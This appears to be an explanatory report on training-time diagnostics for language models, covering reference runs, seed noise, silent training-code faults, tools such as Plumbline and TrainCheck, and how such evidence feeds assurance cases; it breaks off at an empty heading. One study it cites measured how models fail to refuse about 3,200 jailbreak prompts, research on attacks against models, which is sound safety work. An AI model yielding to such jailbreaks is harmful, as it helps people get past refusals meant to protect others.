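# Training-time diagnostics: measuring how training changes a model, and recording the evidence in an assurance case

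## What training changes and what an assurance case must show

Training-time diagnostics are measurements that developers take while an AI model trains, or on copies saved during training, to find out what the training is doing to it. The simplest is a running plot of the model's error. More elaborate ones compare the internals of two saved copies, or trace a behaviour back to the training documents that led to it. Developers mostly use these measurements to catch faults early, but they can also use them as evidence. A developer may need to convince a regulator, a customer or its own board that a model has some property, such as refusing to help build weapons, and what happened during training may be as relevant as tests of the finished model. An assurance case is a structured argument that the model has such a property, together with the supporting evidence.

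### One training step

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, consists of nodes joined by connections, and each connection has a number for its strength, its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights in response to the model's mistakes. It happens in small steps, many thousands of them in a long run. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters* (2021), the official tutorial for a widely used training library, takes the step in this order:

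1. Forward pass. The model takes a batch of training examples and computes a prediction for each. A language model's prediction is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Loss. The code compares the predictions with the right answers and boils the difference down to one number. For language models this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the batch.
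3. Backward pass, or backpropagation. The software works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It starts at the output layer and reuses each layer's result to compute the one before, as *DeepLocalize* (2021), a paper on locating faults in neural networks, lays out. This is possible because the library has recorded every operation as a graph, and PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains how it then applies the chain rule backwards along that graph. The result is the gradient, a list with one slope per weight.
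4. Optimizer update. The optimizer, a separate piece of code, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The simplest form of the update is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta g_t$, where $\theta$ represents the weights, $g$ the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the step size. For example, a model with a single weight, $w = 3$, predicts $wx$. When $x = 2$, the model predicts 6, but the right answer is 10, so the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The gradient is $2(wx - 10)x = -16$, so a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight to $3 + 0.16 = 3.16$. The model then predicts 6.32, and the loss drops to about 13.5.

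The last step is more complicated for large models. Most of them train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which keeps running values (momentum and variance) for every weight, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes. The update therefore depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one, so the update and the current gradient are separate things to measure.

Small mistakes in this training loop can go unnoticed. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the old one unless the code resets it, so if the reset line were missing, the model would still train, but on the wrong gradients. Such a mistake is a process change, meaning a change to how the model trains, as is a deliberate switch of data or reward.

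Developers run the training loop in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and a scoring system rewards or penalises them based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Because the model is then training on its own attempts, a developer has to watch what it does to earn reward as well as the training metrics.

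### Where a diagnostic can attach

Developers can take measurements during a training step by registering a hook, a small function that the library runs whenever the computation reaches a given part of the model. A hook can record that part's output in the forward pass and its gradient in the backward pass. Developers can then see detail for each layer, and with extra software for each example, that the step would otherwise average away or discard. *Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) compares two image classifiers that differed only in one mathematical function between layers. One trained considerably worse, yet the distribution of gradients over the whole network looked much the same for both. Separate plots for each layer showed that several layers of the worse network had gradients of practically zero. The whole-network plot had hidden this because the larger layers near the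 output dominated it.

How much time diagnostics add to training depends on what the developer measures. On a small image task, Schneider and colleagues found that recording quantities training already computes added almost no time. Statistics on individual examples' gradients added at most about 25% to the time of a step, and most measures of curvature (how fast the slope changes) added less than 100%. Measuring once per pass through the data brought the added time close to zero. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, found that four automatic checks added no more than 13% per step on a machine with one graphics chip.

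These are small networks, and the percentages probably do not carry over to a model split across thousands of chips. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes how the software for such a model must first gather the pieces from different chips, though a hook that is switched off adds no overhead. A badly written diagnostic can also alter the run it is meant to observe, because a gradient hook in PyTorch can return a new value that the library uses in place of the real gradient.

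At the end of a training step, the loss, the gradient and the new weights are all available, so logging a few summary numbers takes little extra work. Detail about individual examples is usually gone by then. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of further training for the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a typical dashboard. Every 500 steps, the run logged the loss, the gradient norm (the overall length of the gradient), the count of invalid numbers and how well it used its hardware. A second group of measurements covered what the model could still do, including a syntax score on 200 held-out Python problems and the model's fluency on a fixed set of general text. This second group takes more compute because it needs extra forward passes.

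Loss and gradient norm, the two curves usually plotted during training, can both look healthy while a fault builds up. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a run with a deliberately injected numerical fault in the attention computation, the part of the model that relates words to each other. The pattern of weight updates left its normal range about 4,000 steps before the loss started to rise, while loss and gradient norm were still falling. This is good evidence that a problem can develop without showing in the usual curves. Because it was a single run and the researchers knew which fault to look for, it is much weaker evidence that update patterns would reveal an unfamiliar fault.

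The remaining place to measure is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. An analyst can study it after the fact, on other machines, without endangering the training run. The measurement can also be handed to someone else, and it is easier to repeat than a live training step. For *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), researchers loaded saved models, ran forward passes over 5,000 texts and recorded six kinds of internal values without changing any weights. They repeated the scan on random subsets, five times at each of two sizes, and got peaks of the same order of magnitude.

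Checkpoints take up storage and time. *BitSnap* (2025) gives the usual format as 16 bits for each weight and 32 bits for each optimizer value. Adam keeps two values per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes for the weights and another 560 for the optimizer state. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that saving can take 12% of total training time, and 43% in bad cases. Much of this overhead exists already, since developers save every few hundred steps to recover from crashes. Recovery needs only the latest checkpoint, though, so someone has to decide in advance which older ones to keep for diagnostics. Most measurements need only the weights, which are a fifth of the volume here. Restarting the run from a checkpoint, for example to see how it would have gone with different data, also requires the optimizer state. Developers can recover what happened between two checkpoints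 only if they also kept the data and its order.

### Changed, changed how much, and does it matter?

People reading a diagnostic often confuse three questions: whether training changed the model, by how much, and whether the change matters for the property in question.

Training almost always changes a model, since practically every step moves the weights. The useful question is whether a change to the training process, such as new data, made the model different from what it would otherwise have become. Answering that requires comparing the model with one from a reference run, a training run without the change.

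Measuring how much training changes a model requires choosing a measure and knowing its noise floor, which is how far it varies between runs that were meant to be identical. Different measures can disagree completely. In another of Schneider and colleagues' runs, the curvature fell steadily for about the first 100 steps, while the loss, the gradient norm and the distance travelled by the weights stayed almost constant and made training look stuck. The model then began to learn. The distance between weights can also be large when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Swapping the order of the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections, gives many weights new values but leaves every output the same. A small amount of training can also have a large effect. The *International AI Safety Report* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken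 from stronger ones.

Whether a change matters depends on the claim. A persistent fall in the T-Rex syntax score would matter a great deal to a claim that the model writes working code, and perhaps not at all to a claim that it keeps personal data private. Even a precise diagnostic isn't enough to establish this by itself, so an assurance case must give the reasoning that connects the score to the property being claimed.

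### Claim, argument, evidence

An assurance case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a stated use in a stated environment. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) takes this definition from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing assurance cases as diagrams. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

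Suppose a company fine-tunes its customer-service assistant on new transcripts. The company claims that the assistant still declines at least 98% of requests for another customer's personal details in English-language chat. The evidence is that the final checkpoint declined 1,982 of 2,000 test requests. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the test requests resemble the ones real users send, the test used the same settings as the live service, and 99.1% is far enough above the target that luck is an unlikely explanation. A training-time diagnostic can strengthen or weaken that argument. If a comparison of checkpoints showed that fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model handles long conversations, and the test contained only short ones, there would be reason to doubt that the test requests resemble real ones.

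Some real assurance cases omit the argument linking the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for advanced AI that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. Its larger criticism is that safety cases for such systems concentrate on tests at the point of release. It points out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, where testing is one step among many. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed building the case alongside development, with separate arguments for the data, the learning and the verification.

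This is the best reason to put training-time evidence into a safety case, but the comparison with engines is limited. Aerospace engineers have decades of experience of which design decisions prevent which failures. AI developers have much less experience to support a claim that a particular training decision produces a safe model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also stresses that a safety case is an argument about the outcome achieved, so a careful account of the training still has to end in a claim about the model.

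### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Evidence about the process shows that people ran the diagnostic on the right checkpoint, with working code and the intended data, while evidence about the product shows what the model is like.

Software engineers have argued for decades over how far evidence about the development process can stand in for evidence about the software itself. Direct proof is often out of reach. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) cites an estimate that it would take 114,155 years of testing to show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Many standards therefore prescribe a process for suppliers and treat compliance as grounds for confidence. Habli and colleagues object that a good process does not necessarily lead to a good product, and that an argument connecting the two is missing.

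For example, the company's record for the assistant could have said only that competent staff tested the right checkpoint with the approved test set, and that the test ran to completion. That record would be just as true if the model had declined 900 out of 2,000 requests.

Process evidence is meant to show that the product evidence can be trusted. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, call product evidence "direct" and process evidence "backing", and say that a safety goal normally needs both. For example, training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate values in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* warns that a hook can then fire twice and count everything double. The resulting figure may look plausible, and finding the error takes a record of how the hooks were set up.

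Measurements taken during a training run do not fit neatly into this division. A smooth gradient curve is more than proof that someone took measurements, but it describes the run and is only indirect evidence about the finished model. It seems best to treat it as weak product evidence and to write out the reasoning meant to connect the run to the model.

Hawkins (2025) argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that the two kinds of argument should be separate but linked, because mixing them produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose sight of the risk. He cites the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which judged the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

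The amount of process evidence needed depends on which decisions or claims rely on the reading. Habli and colleagues recommend matching the rigour of the process to the confidence that the product argument needs from it. An engineer who checks the gradient norm to decide whether to restart a job can rely on an ordinary log. If the company cites a checkpoint comparison in its claim about personal data, it should be able to show which checkpoints it compared, on what data and with what code.

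## Setting up a fair comparison and checking the training code

Suppose a developer adds new transcripts to a fine-tuning dataset, and the resulting model refuses more requests than the previous one. The new data may be the cause, but an updated software library or a different data order can also change the refusal rate. To attribute the difference to the new data, the developer needs a reference run that matches the changed run in everything else, and a measurement of the noise floor, which is how much the refusal rate varies between runs with no deliberate changes.

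### Branching from one checkpoint

The cleanest way to get a reference run is to start both runs from the same checkpoint:

1. Save the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the training data.
2. Continue training from there twice, once with the old process and once with a single alteration.
3. Keep the number of steps, the learning-rate schedule, the software versions and the type of chip the same, and test both models on the same prompts.
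4. Repeat the unchanged branch several times with different random seeds, to measure the noise floor.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used this design on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Training continued from an early checkpoint, about 49 billion tokens in, in separate branches on web text, mathematics, safety material and other sources. Each branch got 500 million tokens of its own text, so the branches differed in the content of their training text but not the amount. Swapping data in this way gives a cleaner comparison than adding it, because extra data brings extra steps and often a different learning-rate schedule. Every branch then went through the same post-training, the supervised fine-tuning and preference training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

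It also helps to keep a checkpoint from each stage. A branch can finish with a higher refusal rate because fine-tuning gave it a higher rate or because it lost less of that rate in the next stage, and the final models alone don't show which. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the branches refused similarly after fine-tuning and diverged only later, under identical further training.

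### Why identical runs differ

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In pretraining, it usually sets the initial weights and the order of the data. When a run branches from a checkpoint, the weights already exist, so the seed mostly sets the data order.

Two training runs with the same seed usually differ on graphics chips (GPUs). Many processors on a GPU each compute a piece of the gradient and add it to the total when they finish, in an order that varies from run to run. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, where $(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8$ comes out as 0, while $10^8 - 10^8 + 10^{-6}$ gives the correct $10^{-6}$.

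These tiny differences grow quickly. Chang and colleagues started three runs of a 1-billion-weight model from the same seed, code and settings. After one step, nearly all the blocks of weights differed by a few parts in a million, and after 100 steps the gap was about 2% of the size of the weights. The logged loss, printed to four digits, was identical until somewhere between steps 7 and 26. They also repeated a whole pretraining run from its original seed. The repeat's final weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

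Developers can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues found that this slowed the backward pass of one widely used attention routine by up to 37.9%, and that their better scheduling recovered part of the lost speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a full set of deterministic routines with minimal overhead. Even then, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out, results are generally exactly repeatable only if the chip type and software version stay the same.

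Determinism is very useful for debugging because engineers can replay a fault exactly, but developers still need repeated runs with different seeds to learn how much an irrelevant change would have moved the result. If the unchanged run repeats perfectly, its noise appears to be zero, and any difference in the changed branch looks meaningful. The change did cause that difference, but a trivial alteration would also have caused one. Chang and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which changing one bit of one initial weight caused about as much spread in final performance as any other source of randomness.

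### Measuring the noise floor

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses repeated runs of the unchanged training recipe as its control condition. Its benchmark had 1,000 questions, which gives an error bar of about ±3.4 percentage points, but that accounts only for which questions happened to be in the test. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, and the researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences "finer than our ruler could resolve".

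Each metric needs its own noise floor. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-weight model fine-tuned with two seeds under each of three recipes. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for the rate of harmful answers, but 8 points for the rate of refusing harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark. A four-point change would therefore deserve attention in the harmful-answer rate but mean little in the refusal rate. Ordinary accuracy tests can be just as unstable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of about 3.6 points) across five fine-tuning seeds on COPA, a small reasoning test.

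What varies between repeats also matters. Chang and colleagues built 150 models from 25 data mixtures, with three pretraining seeds for each mixture and two post-training seeds for each pretrained model. They sent every model about 3,200 jailbreaks (harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a refusal). For each prompt, they compared how often pairs of models failed to refuse. The second row of the table comes from extra reruns on one of the 25 mixtures.

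| What the two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained model, with post-training data in a different order | 0.984 |
| Data and pretraining seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

A noise floor measured on branches of one checkpoint is therefore right for comparing those branches, but far too small for comparing models from separate pretraining runs. Overall rates also vary between pretraining runs. When Chang and colleagues used one model per data mixture to judge which mixture gave more easily broken models, they got the opposite ranking from the six-model average in 23.4% of comparisons.

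### A worked example

Five unchanged runs have refusal rates of 4.1, 4.4, 3.9, 4.3 and 4.3%. The mean is 4.2% and the standard deviation (SD) is 0.2 percentage points. The changed run has a refusal rate of 5.0%.

The difference is four standard deviations, which sounds overwhelming. If the noise were normally distributed and its size known exactly, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 16,000 runs. But five runs give only a rough idea of the noise, and there is just one changed run, with luck of its own. A prediction test allows for both:

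$$t = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}}{\text{SD}\sqrt{1 + 1/n}} = \frac{5.0 - 4.2}{0.2\sqrt{1 + 1/5}} \approx 3.65$$

The 1 under the square root accounts for the changed run's own noise, and the 1/5 accounts for the uncertainty in the mean of the five references. Five references give 4 degrees of freedom, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.02. If the change had no effect, a new run would land at least this far from the mean about 2% of the time. 95% of further unchanged runs should fall between roughly 3.6% and 4.8%, and 5.0% is outside that range. The test assumes that the noise is roughly normal and that the changed process is no noisier than the old one, but five runs are too few to establish either assumption.

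Suppose the developer checked twenty metrics and refusal was the one that stood out. If nothing had changed and the metrics were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of metrics, which gives 0.0025. The refusal result no longer passes, because the changed run would have needed a rate of about 5.7%. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when metrics are correlated, as refusal metrics often are, but it is still better than ignoring the other nineteen metrics.

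A non-significant result after correction doesn't show that the change was harmless, because comparing one changed run with five reference runs can only detect large effects. If the developer had named the refusal rate in advance as the deciding metric, the p-value of 0.02 would need no correction. Otherwise, the developer can repeat the changed run. Five changed runs that averaged 5.0% with the same spread would give a t of 6.3 with 8 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.0002, well below the corrected threshold.

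### Setting the threshold in advance

The developer should write down the threshold before seeing the result, along with what happens if a run exceeds it, because a threshold chosen afterwards is easy to adjust until the result passes. Chang and colleagues did this when they tried to speed up fine-tuning by changing how the training state was split across chips. They ran the old settings twice for 50 steps and noted the largest gap in loss between the two runs at any step. A new setting would pass if its loss stayed within 1.25 times that gap of the old settings' loss at every step. They rejected one candidate because its gap reached 1.22, above the limit of 0.81. Another passed and ran about three times as fast, so they adopted it after further checks on the finished models.

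They then ran two jobs at once on the same chips, which should not change the arithmetic, but four of six copies failed the same check. With only one pair of reference runs, they could not tell whether sharing the chips had changed training or the limit was too tight. This is a good reason to do more than two reference runs, even if they are short.

In another case they had rebuilt the original pretraining code and expected its error on held-out text to stay within 1% of the published run's, but it differed by up to 4.7%. Their rule required them to stop and diagnose, so they ran the rebuilt code a second time and found that its two runs differed from each other by at least as much. They went ahead, and recorded that they had missed the threshold and that part of their justification came afterwards, so that someone judging the work can decide whether to accept it.

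### When a second full run costs too much

Repeating post-training is often practical, but repeating pretraining rarely is. For Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-weight model, post-training took about 30 GPU-hours and a pretraining rerun took about 745. They cite another group's 7-billion-weight runs, which took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on older chips. The largest models need far more. There are several substitutes for a rerun, all weaker.

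A developer can run the full comparison, including repeats, on a model a hundredth of the size. However, the noise may differ with model size. In Chang and colleagues' data, the correlation between pretraining seeds was 0.78 at 150 million weights, 0.77 at 300 million and 0.81 at 1 billion. These figures don't justify extrapolating to a model hundreds of times larger. A small model may also lack the behaviour being studied.

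Both branches can start from a checkpoint of the real model and stop after a few hundred or thousand steps. Such short branches catch immediate effects but can miss gradual ones. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced a real software fault in a small language model. The fault raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000, so a much shorter branch could easily have shown no effect. A short branch from the middle of a run also misses any effects that appear when the learning rate falls at the end.

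**Extra seeds for the most important configuration.** Most experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) were single runs, because the runs at 3 billion weights alone consumed about a trillion tokens. The researchers added two seeds for the configuration that their conclusions relied on most. On one measure, the average improvement came from two of the three seeds, while the third got slightly worse. The other configurations were not repeated, so how much their results vary between seeds is unknown.

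*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures seed noise by averaging each run's score over its last few checkpoints and taking the standard deviation of those averages across runs. When there is only one run, it proposes using the variation among that run's last checkpoints instead, which requires only some extra testing. But those checkpoints share almost their entire training history, so their variation cannot include differences between runs and probably understates the seed noise.

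Without any of these, a developer can still report that two models differ, but attributing the difference to the process change would be mostly a guess.

### Faults that leave the loss looking normal

A fair comparison can still mislead if both branches run the same faulty code. Both then train the wrong model, and comparing them doesn't reveal the fault because it affects both equally. Engineers call such a fault silent when training continues without an error message and the loss keeps falling.

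Jiang and colleagues describe a well-known error in the 2022 training of BLOOM-176B, an open language model, which took three and a half months on 384 GPUs. The software split most layers across GPUs but kept full copies of some small layers on each GPU, and these copies should have stayed identical. A bug in gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, applied the cap to those layers on only the first GPU. The copies drifted apart for ten days before anyone noticed, with no visible effect on the loss. In a collection of 88 silent errors, Jiang and colleagues traced 32% to the user's own code and another 32% to the training framework. Most of the rest came from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers.

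### Plumbline

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to look for such faults before a long run begins. It checks each part of the training process separately against a reference that the code under test did not produce. Depending on the part, the reference may be the model's official release files, an exact result derived mathematically, or an independent implementation.

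Where only one output can be correct, the check demands an exact match:

- For every row of training data, the tokens and the loss mask (which marks the tokens the model should learn to produce) must equal those that the official chat format gives.
- Before loading a model, the check fills every weight with an invalid number, so any weight that the loading code skips is obvious.
- After a save and a restart, the restored state must match the saved state bit for bit.
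- After one step at a learning rate of zero, the exported model must be identical to the original.

Gradients can't match exactly because of rounding, so Plumbline compares them within a measured tolerance. The check takes the first layers of the released model, with their real weights, and runs one training step in the framework. It runs the same step in the model developer's own published code, on an ordinary processor in 32-bit arithmetic. For each group of layers, such as the attention layers, it then computes

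$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the framework's gradient and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the reference gradient. An $s$ of 0.05 means that the error is 5% as long as the reference gradient itself.

The limit on $s$ depends on two noise floors. $F_1$ is the difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe. $F_2$ is the difference between the reference in 16-bit and in 32-bit arithmetic, included because the framework mostly trains in 16-bit. The group fails if $s > 4\max(F_1, F_2)$. For example, if $F_1$ is 0.003 and $F_2$ is 0.01, the limit is 0.04. The check repeats this for each supported setting, usually changing one at a time, so a failure narrows the problem to one group of layers under one setting.

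The factor of four leaves fairly little margin on either side. In tests of three models on three frameworks, steps without a known defect reached up to 3.44 times the larger noise floor, and steps that failed because of a known defect started at 4.35 times. A new type of layer could plausibly produce a healthy result above four or a faulty one below it. The steps without a known defect may also have had defects that nobody had found.

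Two further rules guard against checks that pass too easily. If a tolerance could hide a fault, the check plants that fault in a copy of its input and passes only if it catches the fault. If a comparison cannot be completed, the result is "inconclusive" or "not evaluated", never a pass. The second rule would be worth copying in any assurance case, because readers can easily mistake a missing result in a long table of passes for another pass. An AI coding agent chooses and runs the checks, but the rules are fixed for each version of the system, and a human approves the plan and confirms each problem.

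In September and October 2026, Amazon's team applied Plumbline to 13 combinations of 5 models and 3 training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of which were silent. The team grouped them as follows.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differed from the release | 12 | 11 | One model never trained on the token that ends a reply |
| Layers failed when split across chips or run with other settings | 14 | 6 | Some weights received eight times their gradient |
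| Failures at particular text lengths | 9 | 1 | A run ran out of memory at its second step |
| Optimizer updates got lost or went wrong | 7 | 4 | 92% of sampled weights that should have moved stayed put |
| The resumed state differed from the saved one | 5 | 5 | The optimizer lost its step count after a restart |
| Conversion altered the model | 10 | 5 | Loading transposed a matrix in all 32 expert subnetworks |
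| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 | The first run never completed a step |

A falling loss is weak evidence that training code is correct, as the transposed matrices show. They were square, so their shapes still fitted, but training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of the 1.48 that a correct load would have given. The loss then fell, and the run passed Plumbline's tests of whole runs, which check stability and not the value of the loss. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed those tests. Checks of individual parts against a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32. Measuring the noise between repeated runs helped with the lost step count. Repeats without a restart never differed in loss by more than 0.02%, whereas the restarted run's loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of a run without a restart.

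Wen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A check needs a trusted reference, and one of the five models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had no suitable implementation to serve as one, so the gradient check could not assess its layers. If the framework runs the same code as the reference, comparing them can't reveal a bug in that code. The gradient check covers only one step of the first few layers, so other checks have to catch faults that appear only at full depth or over many steps. Plumbline records how a whole run compares with an accepted earlier run but doesn't yet pass or fail it. The figure of 61 can't be converted into a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the checks missed.

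### TrainCheck

TrainCheck, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, infers rules for correct training from healthy runs of a few small example programs. It first records what happens in these runs, including calls to the training library and fingerprints of the weights. It then proposes rules that fit a handful of templates, such as "these two values always match" or "this call always comes before that one", and tests them against the recordings. It looks for the conditions under which each rule holds and discards any rule for which it finds none. During the real run, it raises an alarm when a rule's conditions apply and the rule fails.

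TrainCheck detects the BLOOM fault with the rule that weights must be identical across GPUs if the software has copied them rather than split them. It derived this rule from an example that used only two GPUs. In a small reproduction of the fault, gradient clipping first went wrong in the second step, and TrainCheck raised the alarm in the third.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm for anomalies such as loss spikes and stalls detected 2 in total. On healthy programs, fewer than 2% of checks gave false alarms when the rules came from five or six examples, and fewer than 5% when they came from two or three. TrainCheck typically added less than 2% to the running time of realistic workloads. A person still has to interpret the alarms.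 In one previously undiagnosed case, TrainCheck raised 100 alarms, and 52 of them pointed to the actual fault.

TrainCheck's 18 out of 20 is a detection rate on known errors, so it isn't comparable to Plumbline's count of 61 problems. The rate also depends on having suitable examples to derive rules from. TrainCheck detected an average of 76% of those 18 errors with rules from five randomly chosen tutorials, and 91% with rules from only two earlier runs of the same program under other configurations. It stores fingerprints of the weights instead of their values, so it can detect that two copies differ but not that a number is slightly too large.

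Wen and colleagues raise a more basic objection to references that come from training code. When a framework first supports a new model, all of its runs use the same new code, so comparing them with each other can miss a fault in that code. If TrainCheck learned from an example program with the fault, it would treat the fault as normal. Plumbline avoids this problem where it has an outside reference, but most of its checks finish before the long run starts. TrainCheck keeps checking during the run, which matters for faults such as a driver that loses data between GPUs, one of the 18 faults it detected. It missed two, including a bug in the code that saves checkpoints, where Plumbline's bit-for-bit comparisons are strongest.

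## Reading loss, gradients and updates during the run

A training run produces a handful of summary numbers at every step. Engineers usually start with the loss, then look at the gradient, the optimizer's changes to the weights, and finally extreme values inside the network, because each group helps to explain the one before it. Very few of these numbers have a healthy value that holds for every model, so engineers mostly compare each curve with its own recent values or with the same curve from a reference run.

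### Loss

For a language model, the training loss on a batch of $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for the $i$-th correct token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. The loss falls as the model learns, but it also moves with the difficulty of the text in the batch.

A sudden jump, a slow rise or an early plateau in the loss is a bad sign, though each can have a harmless cause. In *K2-V2* (2025), a university team's account of training an open model with 70 billion weights, the loss ran at a different level in each of the four stages after pretraining because the mixture of text had changed. Late in pretraining, the loss stagnated when the learning rate dropped below 1% of its peak. The team prevented this by holding the rate at 1%.

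Held-out loss applies the same formula as training loss to a fixed set of text that the model never trains on, so it doesn't vary with the difficulty of each training batch. If it rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is probably memorising the training data. It can also rise because the training data has become less like the held-out text, as when a developer fine-tunes on chat transcripts and measures loss on web pages. A suspiciously low value may mean that some held-out text leaked into the training data.

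### Gradient norm and clipping

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, $\lVert g \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, computed over the whole model or one layer. If one layer has a norm of 3 and 24 others have 0.1 each, the whole-model norm is 3.04. If those 24 layers stopped learning because their gradients fell to zero, the whole-model norm would drop only to 3.00.

Unusual batches, sharper curvature, numerical faults and badly scaled data can all raise the gradient norm. Schneider and colleagues fed a network pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which distorted the gradients without causing an error message. Slow drift in the norm is harder to interpret. In the K2 run, the norm rose until about halfway through pretraining and then fell. It normally rises towards the end, and the team had no explanation for the difference.

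A low gradient norm doesn't necessarily mean that training is going well either. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of correcting a numerical problem in reinforcement learning. The method with the smallest gradient norm had discarded 95% of the model's responses, so most of the batch contributed no gradient. In *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the gradient of one attention matrix in a run whose loss later exploded. The gradient's spectral norm, a related measure of size, fell from 0.08 to 0.01 while the problem was developing.

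Most large runs clip the gradient. If its norm exceeds a cap $c$, the software shrinks every slope by the same factor:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

If the gradient norm is 4 and the clipping cap is 1, clipping shrinks every slope to a quarter of its size. The log should record the share of recent steps that hit the cap and the norm before clipping, since the norm afterwards can never exceed the cap. A rising share means that gradients are growing, perhaps only because someone reduced the batch size and made them noisier. A share near 100% may just mean that the cap is too low. A low cap matters less with Adam, which already divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so shrinking all of them equally changes little. Clipping mainly limits the influence of outlier steps and does not guarantee stability, as Qiu and colleagues' run diverged even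 with a cap of 1.

### Updates and weights

The update ratio shows how far a step moved a layer relative to the layer's size:

$$r = \frac{\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rVert}{\lVert \theta_t \rVert}$$

If a layer's weights have a norm of 50 and the step has a length of 0.05, the ratio is 0.001. The ratio follows the learning rate, rising during warm-up and falling as the rate decays. An unexpected rise can mean that the steps have become too large or that the weights have shrunk. The same step on weights with a norm of 25, for example, gives a ratio of 0.002. A ratio of zero is normal for a frozen layer. In any other layer, it suggests rounding or lost updates like those that Plumbline found. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can't represent changes of much less than 0.2% to a weight, so updates with a ratio of 0.001 would mostly be lost if the software didn't also keep a 32-bit copy of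 the weights.

Update size is most useful alongside the gradient norm. With plain gradient descent, tiny updates suggest a learning rate that is too low if the gradient is large, or a plateau in the loss if the gradient is also tiny. If the updates stay large but the weights stop getting further from their starting point, the optimizer is probably jumping back and forth across a valley in the loss.

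The weight norm, $\lVert \theta \rVert$, grows as the model learns and shrinks through weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In the K2 run, it peaked near step 200,000 of 1.25 million and then gradually declined. Runaway growth is clearly a bad sign, but a long decline can also cause problems in some layers.

### Activations and attention

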